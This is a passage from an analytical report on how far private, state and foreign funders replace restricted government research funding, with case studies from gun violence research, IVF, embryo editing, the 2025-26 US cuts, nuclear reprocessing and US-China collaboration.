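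One possible reason is that public research may give drug companies ideas for products, so cutting it would eventually leave them with fewer projects worth paying for. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues estimate that an extra $10 million in NIH funding leads to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. They used quirks in NIH's review rules that gave some research areas more money for reasons unrelated to their promise.

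These results do not necessarily contradict the finding that private funding rises when federal funding falls. Babina and colleagues measured private money given to university scientists, while Moretti and colleagues measured all private research spending in an industry or company. A company could sponsor a university laboratory that has lost its grant and still reduce its own research as public discoveries become scarcer. Defense spending also often pays for technology that companies can develop further, which is less true of research on gun violence or early embryos.

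University research after the Vietnam War shows both effects over a longer period. *Retreating from Science*, by Gross and colleagues, examines the Defense Department's university funding, which fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. Many young scientists who had relied on this funding moved to industry, and some became more likely to patent. But universities produced fewer PhDs and less research, and science-based innovation in related technologies declined overall. An early rise in patents can therefore be a poor guide to a field's long-run progress.

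### Gun violence research

In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, from using injury prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control." The rule, known as the Dickey amendment, did not forbid research on guns. But Congress also redirected $2.6 million of the CDC's budget, the amount the agency had spent on gun injury research the year before, to traumatic brain injury. CDC officials then largely avoided the subject of guns. In 2011 Congress extended similar wording to the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

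Replacing the lost $2.6 million a year for twenty years would have cost $52 million, which a single large foundation could have paid. The Joyce Foundation in Chicago supported the research throughout, and Garen Wintemute, an emergency physician in California, spent more than $1 million of his own money on it.

Larger commitments came about two decades after the amendment. In 2016 California approved $5 million over five years for a research center led by Wintemute. In 2018 the foundation now called Arnold Ventures committed $20 million to a national research program run by RAND, a policy research organization. Congress made clear that year that the CDC could study gun violence, and it has funded this research since fiscal year 2020. The first year's $25 million, split equally between the CDC and NIH, was more than Arnold's entire commitment.

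Stark and Shah (2017), in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death*, compared research on gun violence with research on other causes of death in the United States between 2004 and 2015. Based on the number of deaths, they expected gun violence research to receive about $1.4 billion in federal funding, but it received $22 million, or 1.6 percent of that amount. It had 4.5 percent of the expected number of publications.

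This comparison shows that private and state funders had not brought gun violence research close to the size of research on similarly deadly problems. It does not isolate the effect of the amendment, because the field was already small in 1996 and the number of deaths is only one reason to study a subject.

Companies probably stayed away from gun violence research because it offered no product to sell. Cost was less of an excuse for foundations, but they might have feared political criticism, and young scientists had little reason to enter a field with so few grants. Public attention after mass shootings helped change this. Sympathy for victims was not enough on its own, since there had been many victims in the 1990s too.

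Private funders could also more easily pay for individual studies than for national data. The last year the CDC's large telephone survey asked people in every state about guns in the home was 2004. RAND researchers later had to estimate gun ownership by state from other surveys and suicide statistics. Most of the foundation-funded work was still published openly, so the gap limited the questions scientists could answer much more than it limited access to their findings.

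### In vitro fertilization

In 1971 the physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynecologist Patrick Steptoe asked Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC) for long-term support for their research on human conception. The council refused. Johnson, Franklin and colleagues (2010), who studied the council's archives, found that its reviewers gave infertility a lower priority than population control, feared that children might be born with abnormalities, and wanted more experiments on primates first.

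Some of the reasons for the refusal did not concern in vitro fertilization (IVF) itself. The MRC had invited the two men to join its own clinical research center, but they preferred a grant at Cambridge, where the reviewers thought the medical facilities were inadequate. The reviewers also disliked the pair's press publicity. The refusal became the council's policy on IVF for eight years, so in practice it worked much like a funding restriction.

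Edwards and Steptoe continued with private money, including donations from the American heiress Lillian Lincoln Howell. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in July 1978, and the MRC began to support the research soon after a second healthy birth. Private money could replace an MRC grant quickly because the work needed only a small team and one hospital, and Steptoe already had access to patients. No one can say whether an MRC grant would have produced a baby sooner, and the council might have insisted on the primate experiments, which would have taken time.

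Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe opened a private clinic, Bourn Hall, in 1980, and patients' fees could then support their IVF work. Private money also supported IVF in the United States. A 1975 federal rule required a national ethics board to review IVF research before the government could fund it. The board ceased to exist in 1980 and nobody replaced it, so the government in effect funded no IVF research until Congress removed the requirement in 1993. The country's first IVF baby was still born in 1981, after treatment at a privately supported clinic in Virginia.

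Fees gave clinics a strong reason to raise pregnancy rates, but less reason to study early development or test treatments that patients were already buying. A clinic that pays for a randomized trial of an optional extra may find that it should stop selling that extra. Britain's fertility regulator now publishes ratings of these extras because many lack good evidence. Private money therefore replaced government funding much more fully for developing IVF as a treatment than for the basic research around it.

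### Companies that want to edit embryos

Gene editing in human embryos is a less exact example of replacement because there was hardly any federal money to replace. US law already barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos when Chinese scientists reported the first editing of human embryos in 2015, and NIH confirmed that year that it would not fund embryo editing. Scientists in Oregon reported their own experiments in 2017, paid for by their university, foundations and a Korean research institute.

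Companies entered the field later. In 2025 the San Francisco company Preventive announced that it had raised nearly $30 million to study whether embryo editing could safely prevent inherited disease. Its backers include the technology executives Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong. Another American start-up, Manhattan Genomics, announced similar plans that year, while several scientific societies called for a ten-year moratorium on using edited embryos to start pregnancies.

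To profit, the investors need either a change in US law or customers abroad. In late 2015 Congress stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. About ten years after the first experiments, investors were willing to fund the research even though they could not legally sell the result in the United States. This suggests that firms don't always wait for a market to exist before entering a field.

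Private funding may also shift the field from studying how embryos develop toward making editing reliable enough for parents to use. Preventive has promised to publish its findings, including unfavorable ones. It is too early to tell whether its investors will accept publishing a result that could help a competitor, or a bad one that would make the company hard to sell.

### State and foundation responses in 2025 and 2026

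The federal cuts of 2025 and 2026, including the grant terminations, are testing replacement on a much larger scale than any of these cases. The biggest state commitments so far are substantial, but they cover only some of the affected research, and the money will arrive late.

| Loss or response | Amount | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Unspent money in terminated NIH grants | $2.45 billion | February to August 2025; courts and settlements later restored many grants |
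| Fall in annual funding for NSF's six traditional research divisions | $860 million | Fiscal years 2024 to 2026 |
| Texas fund for dementia research | $3 billion | Voters approved it in November 2025 |
| California bond for immunology (Proposition 38) | $8.4 billion | Voters approved it in November 2026 |
| California bond for general research (Senate Bill 895) | $7.5 billion | Vote due in March 2028 |

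California voters approved Proposition 38, a bond measure for health research, by 54 percent to 46 (Zinshteyn, 2026, *Voters approve Prop. 38, a billionaire-backed measure for health research*). Its supporters argued that California needed to keep health research going despite the federal cuts. The bond is more than three times as large as the unspent money in terminated NIH grants nationwide. Repaying it with interest should cost the state about $12 billion over roughly 20 years.

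However, the money is for research on the immune system and related diseases, and half of it will go to a single institute that meets conditions in the measure. Zinshteyn reports that only the California Institute for Immunology and Immunotherapy qualifies. Dembosky (2026), in *California voters pass billionaire's measure to bankroll his own medical lab*, also reports that this half will go to a group that the billionaire Gary Michelson has financed. Michelson is the institute's main funder, wrote the proposition and was by far the largest donor to the campaign for it. A scientist elsewhere in California who lost a federal grant for work on gender or climate can expect little from the measure.

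The Texas fund is an even weaker example of replacement. State leaders modeled it on an existing cancer research fund, and it would probably have gone ahead without the federal cuts. It adds to American research spending, but counting it as a response to the cuts would overstate r.

Senate Bill 895 is closer to a direct replacement. California lawmakers wrote it to counter federal cuts in 2025, when the White House suspended or canceled more than 1,000 research grants in the state. The bill began as a $23 billion bond, according to *Should California backfill science funding Trump cut?* (Zinshteyn, 2026). Lawmakers reduced it to $12 billion, missed the deadline for the 2026 ballot and cut it again to $5 billion before settling on $7.5 billion. The bill sets aside $1 billion of that for new science buildings at the state's public universities, and this money would not pay the staff of a laboratory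 that has lost its grant.

The University of California sponsored the bill, which would invest $7.5 billion in California research, and described the federal threat to its research as one of the most severe in its 158-year history (University of California's *UC-sponsored legislation to invest $7.5 billion in California research* (2026)). The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026. If voters approve the bond, California could have its own science funding agency (LAist's *$7.5B plan for California science agency free from Trump’s influence* (2026)).

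Even then, the vote would come three years after the first terminations. Suppose a federal restriction began in March 2025 and lasted four years. If the state replaced all the lost money from the day of the vote, it would cover only the last of the four years, so r would average 0.25. The state would also need time to sell bonds, choose reviewers and invite applications. Many of the junior scientists who lost their jobs in 2025 would have found other work by then.

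The mismatch between what the federal government cut and what states want to fund is especially clear at the National Science Foundation (NSF). Its total research budget was the same in fiscal years 2024 and 2026, but it moved money to technology programs and other activities. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that the six traditional research divisions lost 16 percent of their funding, with the social sciences down 40 percent and biology down 27 percent. Neither of the voter-approved funds is meant to support social science.

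Foundations have more than enough wealth to replace the $2.45 billion in unspent NIH money, which is less than 0.2 percent of their $1.8 trillion in assets (Smith Arrillaga, 2026, *We're researchers tracking the nonprofit crisis. Philanthropy's response is not enough*). But they usually spend only a small part of those assets each year, and scientists have to compete for it with food banks, schools and other organizations that also lost federal money. Smith Arrillaga argues that foundations are not doing enough for nonprofits in general.

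Foundations' emergency grants for scientists have mostly been small. In 2025 the Spencer Foundation and several partners offered up to $25,000 to education researchers who had lost NSF grants. The full amount would pay for about six weeks of work at the typical small biomedical laboratory in Tham's study. It could help someone finish a paper or keep an assistant for a short time, but it could not replace a multiyear grant.

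The states' capacity also looks smaller next to a general cut. Foster notes in *The NIH funding crisis that could reshape biotech for years to come* that the NIH budget survived a proposed 40 percent cut. A cut of that size to the $27.17 billion NIH gave out in 2025 would remove about $11 billion a year. Both California bonds together would cover less than a year and a half of that, even if the state spent every dollar on the same research and sent some of the money to laboratories in other states.

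## Responses in other countries

Research that loses government money in one country can continue abroad if another government spends more on it, if the scientists move to a country that will fund them, or if they stay and leave the restricted part of a project to foreign partners. The evidence suggests that foreign money and jobs replace only a small part of a large loss, and that breaking up international teams can reduce the output of both sides.

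### How another government can react

A foreign government can pay for some of the stopped work, which raises replacement (r). Some countries may have done this for stem cells after 2001. A government can instead cut its own funding, which lowers r and may make it negative. It might do this because it shares the concerns behind the restriction, or because it sees the other country's cut as a sign that the field is unpromising. The latter may have happened after a critical American report on machine translation in 1966 and Britain's Lighthill report on artificial intelligence in 1973. Finally, a government can leave its funding as it was, which leaves r unchanged.

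In the original example, a rule stopped $200 million of a field's $1 billion in funding, and e was 0.7. Suppose that domestic funders replace $80 million of the lost funding, so r is 0.4 before any foreign government reacts.

| Reaction abroad | Change in foreign funding | r | Fall in world output | Delay to a result ten years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the gap | $60 million more | 0.7 | 4.2% | 5 months |
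| Carry on as before | None | 0.4 | 8.4% | 11 months |
| Follow the restriction | $60 million less | 0.1 | 12.6% | 17 months |

When one government restricts research funding, another government's share of the world's research rises even if it spends no more than before, so it can appear to be filling the gap. An increase in its spending counts as replacement only if it would not have spent the money without the restriction.

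### Research on neglected diseases

The best direct evidence on how governments react to each other's research budgets comes from funding for diseases that mainly affect poor countries. *Strategic Interaction among Governments in the Provision of a Global Public Good* (Kyle, Ridley and Zhang, 2018) examines spending on 15 infectious and parasitic diseases, including HIV, malaria and dengue, from 2007 to 2014. The data cover 259 government agencies and 139 foundations and other nonprofit funders in 41 countries.

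An outbreak or a promising discovery can lead several governments to spend more at once, so simply comparing American and foreign spending on each disease would be misleading. When Kyle and colleagues made that comparison, they found that foreign agencies spent slightly more on diseases where American spending was higher. To separate foreign agencies' reaction to American spending from these shared causes, the researchers used changes in the membership of the congressional committees that set the American budget. Research spending tends to rise when more committee members come from states with large research universities, and who sits on these committees should have little to do with a health budget in another country, such as France.

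Using this method, the researchers estimated that a 10 percent increase in American spending on a disease led other governments to spend about 3 percent less on it the following year. The decrease was about 2 percent when foundations and nonprofits were also counted. If cuts have the opposite effect, as the researchers assumed in their model, a 10 percent American cut would lead other funders to spend 2 to 3 percent more.

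Kyle and colleagues calculate that an extra American dollar raises total spending by only 70 to 80 cents, which implies an r of 0.2 to 0.3. They assume the American share of spending is about half, but in their data the US government supplied 59 percent, other governments 17 percent, and foundations and nonprofits the remaining quarter. With those shares, the 2 percent response would replace about 13 cents of each lost dollar, and foreign governments alone would replace about 8 cents. These lower figures are also rough, because the study weights small and large agencies' reactions equally.

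Other governments rarely started funding research on a disease because the United States had cut back. They mostly adjusted programs they already had, and reacted more strongly when the disease was common in their own country. So if the restricting government is almost the only funder of a specialty, r may be close to zero at first, because there is no foreign program to expand. The study also covers ordinary budget changes, so it cannot show what would happen if the largest funder withdrew completely.

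The timing is a weakness of the estimate. When the researchers allowed two years for other funders to react, the effect was much smaller and could have been due to chance. One might expect a real reaction to last longer, since agencies need time to plan new grants.

When governments spend less on research that others fund, they could be saving money or sensibly moving it to neglected subjects. Brazil, for example, spent about $0.8 million a year on HIV research and $7 million on dengue, although HIV caused far more illness there. The United States was already spending $840 million a year on HIV. Either motive would lead a government to restore some of its own funding if American funding fell.

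Governments do not always react this way. Ridley points out in Duke Fuqua's *When the U.S. Spends More on Fighting a Disease* that many countries increase funding together after outbreaks that make headlines. They could also cut research funding together after a frightening event if they blamed the research for it.

### Shared benefits and national advantage

A malaria vaccine is useful to a country whether or not that country paid for the research. Neglected disease research is therefore close to what economists call a public good, and governments have a reason to spend less on it when others spend more. This reasoning applies less to weapons, or to technologies whose profits go mostly to the country that develops them first.

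In a field pursued for national advantage, a government may spend mainly to keep up with a rival. If the rival cuts its funding, the government may cut its own, so r could be negative. But the government could also spend more, seeing a chance to take the lead. Its reaction depends on whether it values being ahead or only fears being behind, and the disease study cannot show which reaction is more likely.

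Many fields fall between these cases. Pathogen research can produce vaccines that everyone can use, but it can also produce knowledge relevant to weapons. A foreign government might therefore replace only the vaccine research, or it might secretly replace only the other research, in which case outsiders could not measure r.

### Nuclear fuel reprocessing after 1977

One argument for a unilateral restriction is that it sets an example. The United States tried this with reprocessing, which separates plutonium and leftover uranium from used nuclear fuel. Power stations can use the plutonium as fuel, but governments can also use it in bombs. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

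On 7 April 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States, partly in the hope that other countries would do the same. He refused federal support for a private plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, that was close to completion. Later that year the nuclear regulator ended the proceedings that could have allowed reprocessing, so the owners could not continue with private money alone. The decision was therefore stricter than a funding restriction, and it concerned an industrial technology more than research grants, because chemists had known how to separate plutonium since the 1940s.

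The main countries with reprocessing programs continued them. Britain approved a large new plant in 1978 and opened it in 1994. France expanded its plant at La Hague, and foreign electricity companies paid for much of the work. Japan started a small plant in 1977 and began building a much larger one in 1993. The Soviet Union and India also continued reprocessing. Carter had not asked allies that already had plants to close them, and he accepted that countries with little fuel of their own had a stronger case for reprocessing.

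Some of these countries stopped much later, mainly for other reasons. German companies abandoned a planned plant at Wackersdorf in 1989, after large protests and rising costs, because France could do the work more cheaply. Britain closed its newer plant in 2018 and its older one in 2022, after foreign customers declined to renew their contracts. Uranium had stayed cheap, and few of the reactors that were supposed to make plutonium valuable had been built. France, Russia and India still reprocess fuel.

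Cost also helps explain why commercial reprocessing did not resume in the United States. President Reagan lifted Carter's policy in 1981 but offered no subsidy, and no company has opened a commercial reprocessing plant there since. Most of the work the policy stopped might therefore have ended soon anyway.

Supporters of Carter's decision argue that it helped American diplomats dissuade countries without reprocessing plants from acquiring them. This is plausible, but the decision's effect is hard to separate from that of direct pressure. In 1976, for instance, before Carter took office, South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French plant because the United States had threatened consequences.

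The case suggests that a government with its own plants, contracts and energy plans is unlikely to give them up because an ally has done so. A foreign agency with a few grants in a field would have less to lose by following an ally's restrictions. The case is a poor guide to how much money foreign governments would add to a restricted research field.

### Scientists who moved in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, three-quarters of the American scientists who responded to a poll by the journal *Nature* were thinking about moving abroad, Scoles (2026) reports in *The U.S. is losing its scientists. These countries are cashing in*. Scientists who were already unhappy were probably more likely to respond, and many of those considering a move may not make one.

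*Meet the researchers leaving the US because of Trump's funding cuts* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that nobody has a national count of the researchers who have left. Some of the best data on actual moves come from the American Institute of Physics, which asks new physics PhDs where they live in the winter after they graduate. *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US* (Mulvey, 2026) reports that the share of foreign graduates living outside the US rose from about 16 percent for the 2023–24 academic year to 29 percent for 2024–25, the largest one-year rise in the institute's reliable data. Among American citizens, the share rose from about 5 percent to almost 12 percent over two years.

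These graduates moved abroad, but not necessarily because of research funding. Visa policy changed over the same period, and the survey did not cover their reasons for leaving. A new graduate also takes less experience abroad than the head of a laboratory would.

ITIF (2026) cites a survey of 1,000 NIH-supported biomedical researchers, 13 percent of whom said their laboratories had lost people to other countries because of NIH funding changes. The share of scientists who left must be much smaller, since a laboratory with ten members would count even if only one had left.

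Some US-trained scientists move abroad even in normal times. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed people who had earned science and engineering PhDs at American universities since 1980 and continued to publish. About 10 percent were working abroad five years after graduation and 25 percent after 15 years. Only departures above this normal level could be an effect of the cuts.

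China was also becoming more attractive to researchers before the cuts. Among researchers at a leading AI conference who had taken their first degrees in China, the share still in the country rose from about a third in 2019 to more than two-thirds by 2025, according to an analysis by *The Economist* that Hvylya describes. Growth in Chinese research would probably have caused some of this change even if American funding had been stable.

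Individual cases show how funding can influence researchers' decisions to move abroad. Halley Froehlich, who studies how climate change affects seafood, left the University of California, Santa Barbara, for Helsinki after the government delayed or canceled colleagues' grants. She told Ramakrishnan that she had also worried about school safety and gun violence. The biologists James Letts and Maria Maldonado moved from California to Australia after they had to lay off a staff scientist while waiting for a grant.

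### What recruitment programs can pay for

Many governments have tried to attract U.S. scientists. Agarwal's *Business Coalition Warns Research Funding Chaos Is Fueling New U.S. Brain Drain* describes a report on efforts by 21 countries and the European Union. The EU has committed hundreds of millions to recruitment programs, and Scoles counts about 100 more programs from individual European countries and regions. China has sped up relocation for scientists who lost NIH money, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Trump science funding cuts sending scientists abroad* (2026).

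Canada's program is one of the largest, at $1.2 billion over 12 years, an average of $100 million a year. If each scientist received as much as Froehlich does in Finland, about $3 million over five years, Canada could support about 170 scientists at a time. NIH alone funded about 50,000 lead scientists in 2025. Canada's yearly average is about 4 percent of the $2.45 billion in unspent money that NIH withdrew that year, and some of Canada's money will go to Canadians returning home or to scientists from other countries.

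Even these sums may overstate how much of the lost research other countries replace. If a foreign university uses an existing post to hire an American, it may turn away a local scientist who would have done as much research. The restricted field still gains if the American works on it and the local scientist would not have, but the money then comes from another subject. Recruitment raises the world's total research spending only if the host government adds new money.

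Scientists who move abroad can preserve research that would be hard to restart, because they take their skills and unfinished ideas with them. Their results also remain useful to the country they left. Shvadron and colleagues found that before scientists emigrate from the United States, American organizations account for about 70 percent of patent citations worldwide to their research. For work published after the move, that share is about 50 percent, while the new country's share rises from 2 to 10 percent. So a government that objects only to paying for certain research may still benefit from it after the scientists leave.

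### Partnerships between American and Chinese scientists

Scientists who stay in their own country may be able to leave restricted work to a partner abroad, but political tension can make such partnerships difficult. In 2018, amid tension between the United States and China, NIH began investigating grantees who had not disclosed foreign support. That November, the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, which officially targeted economic espionage but often led to cases about undisclosed Chinese affiliations. Joint research remained legal but became harder to fund and riskier for those involved. The department ended the initiative in 2022.

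In *Scientific Isolation*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) used difference-in-differences to compare 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American coauthors with 17,858 who had relied on European ones. After 2018, the researchers with American ties received about 6 percent fewer citations to each year's papers and published about 9 percent fewer papers in leading journals. Their total number of papers fell by only about 1 percent.

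These researchers found new coauthors outside the United States, but the new coauthors had weaker publication records on average. The losses were largest for the most cited Chinese researchers and for those in fields that Americans dominated. They were also larger when the American coauthor had been the last-named author, who in many sciences leads the laboratory. Researchers whose American partners had played supporting roles lost little. Counting available partners would therefore miss the difficulty of replacing the few people who had led the best projects.

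Aghion and colleagues also estimate that China's total output of papers in leading journals was about 20 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. This estimate is much less certain than the 6 percent figure because it assumes that all Chinese researchers lost as much from each broken partnership as those in the study, and that the new American restrictions caused the whole fall in joint papers. The direct losses in the study come to only about 1 percent of China's papers in leading journals. Li and Wang, in a study with a similar design, found a considerably smaller effect on individual researchers.

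Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, found no significant fall in the number of papers by scientists in China who had built mainly on American research, compared with those who had built mainly on British research. This does not necessarily contradict the results above, because reading and citing American papers is different from working with Americans, and Aghion and colleagues also found little change in the number of papers. The loss seems to have been mostly in quality, which Flynn and colleagues did not measure in this comparison.

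Flynn and colleagues found that scientists in the United States with Chinese names published 2 to 6 percent fewer papers after 2016 than similar colleagues. Students with Chinese names also became 15 percent less likely to start an American PhD. More of them went to other English-speaking countries instead, while enrollment in China did not increase. Their skills were therefore displaced to countries outside the dispute rather than lost.

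### Changing topic to keep funding

Some American scientists responded by changing what they studied. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,926 scientists in the United States who had often worked with Chinese coauthors with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign coauthors came from other countries. After 2018, those with Chinese coauthors received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year. Their total funding fell by an estimated 10.8 percent, though this estimate narrowly misses statistical significance. The smaller drop in total funding is consistent with other sources replacing some of the lost money.

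Scientists with Chinese ties were also more likely to change topic. Those who did received about as much federal money as scientists in the comparison group who changed topic, while those who kept their old topics lost funding. Changing topic may have protected scientists' funding, but those who switched may have been better at winning grants anyway.

Changing topic appeared to protect only some scientists. It did not reduce the losses of scientists of Asian descent or those early in their careers, and in the most sensitive fields, such as nanotechnology, scientists who changed topic lost even more. If a funding rule had the same effect, established researchers in less disputed fields would be best able to move to a permitted subject, and the restricted field might lose its younger members altogether.

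### What losses on both sides imply

The work of Chinese scientists who lost American partners fell in quality, which suggests that the research did not simply move from the United States to China. Stanford SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, which summarizes a study by Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues, reports that life scientists in the United States with Chinese partners published 1.9 percent fewer papers than those with other foreign partners, and that their citations fell by 7.1 percent. Working more with Americans or other foreigners did not make up the difference.

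The United States and China both lost research, so neither took over what the other had given up. This is evidence against full displacement, which would require scientists in other countries to have gained as much as the two lost together. Aghion and colleagues think Europe may have benefited most, but nobody has shown gains that large. In the fields most exposed to the NIH investigations, American and Chinese output both fell relative to the rest of the world in 2019 and 2020. That could mean research slowed overall, but their output would also have fallen in relative terms if other countries had taken over the work.

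Citations are an imperfect measure of this loss. Flynn and colleagues found that scientists in China cited American papers less after 2016, so some American scientists may have lost readers without doing worse research. This problem affects the results for researchers in China less, because citations to the affected researchers also fell among other scientists in China.

Broken partnerships can reduce research output even if total funding stays the same. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each spend $1 million a year on a joint project, and both keep their money after they separate. Each may now lack equipment, data or skills that the other had.

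Restricting funding for a topic need not end collaboration with foreign scientists. Under the stem cell limits, an American scientist could still work with a foreign laboratory that used newer cell lines. But the 2026 pathogen policy also bars federal money for any life sciences research in listed countries. An American scientist with a partner in one of them could lose joint projects on permitted topics as well as the restricted work.

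## When one government is enough and when several must act

Foreign money seems to replace only a small part of what a large funder withdraws, so one government can sometimes slow a field by itself. Whether it needs other governments to join it depends on how long a delay it wants and whether the harm it fears grows with the amount of research or could come from a single laboratory.

### How large a coalition must be

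When several governments adopt the same restriction, their shares of world spending on the field add up. Call the combined share S and the fall in world output they want D. Rearranging the earlier approximation gives the share they need:

**S ≈ D / (e × b × (1 − r))**

Suppose a coalition of governments wants to slow research in a field by 25 percent. This example uses e = 0.7, from the wide range that the evidence on funding cuts allows, and a rule that stops all the members' spending on the field (b = 1). If other funders replace 60 percent of the stopped money, the members must account for about 89 percent of world spending on the field (0.25 ÷ 0.28). If other funders replace 20 percent, the members must account for about 45 percent (0.25 ÷ 0.56).

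The approximation is less accurate for a change this large. If the elasticity is constant, then 1 − D = (1 − S × b × (1 − r))^e, and the required shares are about 84 and 42 percent. The table uses the simpler formula and assumes that the result was ten years away and that the rule lasts until the result arrives.

| Delay wanted | Fall in output | Share needed if r = 0.6 | Share needed if r = 0.2 |
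|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.8% | 17% | 9% |
| 1 year | 9.1% | 32% | 16% |
| 3 years 4 months | 25% | 89% | 45% |
| 5 years | 33% | Impossible | 60% |

The 89 percent figure is probably too pessimistic. For it to hold, funders with 11 percent of world spending would have to replace 60 percent of everyone else's, which means spending six times as much as before. If outsiders could raise their spending by at most half, a coalition with about 57 percent of world spending would reach its goal even if they all raised it that much. Outsiders should therefore replace a smaller share of the lost funding as a coalition grows, unless rich companies or governments enter the field.

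Weakly worded restrictions can weaken a coalition as much as a missing member. If exemptions halve b, the required share doubles, from 45 percent to 89.

S also includes only money that governments control. In a field where companies pay for 60 percent of the research, all governments together have a share of 40 percent, which is too little for a 25 percent slowdown even at r = 0.2. Governments would need a legal prohibition or the companies' cooperation to slow the research that much.

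### When one government can be enough

A single government can slow research if it pays for most of the field. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands reported mutations that let H5N1 bird flu spread among ferrets, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached similar conclusions. The US government funded both projects, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. A US refusal to fund them could therefore have affected the specialty's best-known work on both sides of the Atlantic.

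A government's refusal to fund research is stronger if it covers every agency. The 2014 US funding pause applied to all federal agencies, although only the health department had funded the projects under review. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that this removed any impression that another agency could pay instead. A country can still lose its dominant share of research funding as other countries grow, and America's share of the world's R&D has fallen by more than half since 1960.

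A government that provides a smaller share of a field's funding can still slow the research on its own if few others want to pay for it, as with American gun violence research. Others may become willing to pay when opinion changes or someone finds a way to make money from the work. The restriction itself can also prompt others to pay, as the federal limits on stem cell funding did in California.

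Control of a scarce input or expertise can matter more than money. Some research needs a facility so expensive that no country would build it alone. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett gives the particle physics laboratory CERN and the ITER fusion reactor as examples. If a large contributor left such a project before construction, the others might be unable to continue. Expertise can be just as hard to replace, as some Chinese scientists found when they lost American partners. But a funding rule controls an input only if the government pays for its supply. Scientists can also emigrate with their skills or find a substitute, such as reprogrammed adult cells in place of embryonic ones.

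One government may be enough if it needs only a short delay. At r = 0.2, a funder with 16 percent of the world's spending could delay a result ten years away by one year. But a two-year rule that cuts output by a quarter delays the result by only six months, and by less if other funders were already planning to expand. *Germline genome editing* argues that a moratorium needs a precise account of what it forbids and either a fixed term or an event that ends it. A short delay is useful only if something else, such as a vaccine or a safety standard, will be ready by the time it ends.

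### When one holdout defeats the aim

The coalition formula measures total research, but some results need only one laboratory. Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* sorts global public goods, which benefit every country, by whose effort they require. *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Grace, 2016) reproduces the classification. One country's effort can be enough to provide asteroid defense or new knowledge. Climate protection depends on the total effort of all countries. "Mutual restraint" depends on countries not doing something, and Barrett's examples include not using nuclear weapons and banning biotechnology research.

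Knowledge is hard to suppress because one successful team can be enough to give everyone a discovery. Preventing the discovery then requires restraint from every team that could make it. Agreements to abstain need no shared budget, but Barrett considers them hard to enforce.

In the 2006 chapter, Barrett describes the incentive problem as a prisoners' dilemma. Each country may be better off if all abstain than if none do, but best off if the others abstain while it continues. An agreement to abstain therefore needs a punishment that is severe enough to deter cheating and that its members would carry out. Two countries can each threaten to resume if the other does, but in a large group, abandoning the agreement over one cheat may hurt the remaining members more than tolerating the cheat. The threat to resume is especially awkward for dangerous research, because carrying it out would add to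 the danger the members wanted to avoid.

Some countries may hold out against a ban because they value the research. In a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) objects to its treatment of bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods, since many people have no informed opinion about them and others may want the research. A country that sincerely expects a technique to save lives isn't free-riding on other countries' restraint, so a coalition would have to persuade or pay it rather than just monitor it.

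Restricting only some of the research still helps when the harm depends on the total amount of work. If ten laboratories each have a 1 percent chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident is 9.6 percent. Closing five of them reduces it to 4.9 percent, even if the other five never agree to close. But if the fear is that any one of the ten could publish a recipe for a weapon, closing five may only change who publishes it and when.

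Barrett also points out that when only some countries cut pollution, their industries' costs rise and production may move to countries that have not cut it, which undermines the cuts. Similarly, when only some governments restrict funding for research, the work can move to countries that still fund it, which undermines the restrictions.

### The unilateralist's curse

A holdout can undo the others' restraint without any selfish motive. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member wants to act only if the action would do good overall, but estimates its value with some random error. If the action is harmful, the member who most overestimates its value may still go ahead. A larger group is more likely to include someone whose error is large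 enough to do so.

If each of N funders has a probability p of wrongly funding a harmful project, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten funders and p = 0.2, that chance is about 89 percent. If five of them commit to refusing, it falls only to 67 percent, and if eight do, it is still 36 percent.

The calculation leaves out cost. One small foundation could pay for a cheap experiment, but it could not replace nine other funders of a large program. The curse therefore applies best to cheap projects with results that other people can copy.

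Funders also rarely judge independently, because they read the same reports and consult many of the same experts. If their judgments were perfectly correlated, all ten would make the same decision, and the chance that any of them paid would be 20 percent. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models each judgment as the combination of a common component and a private one. Under that model, the chance that at least one of the ten pays is about 62 percent when the correlation is 0.5.

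When funders' judgments are correlated, one funder is less likely to dissent alone, but all of them are more likely to be wrong together. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. If 14 advisers judge independently, they are all wrong about once in 20 million cases, compared with about once in 66 if their judgments have a correlation of 0.5. So if ten funders all approve a project after reading the same optimistic review, their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten independent judgments would be.

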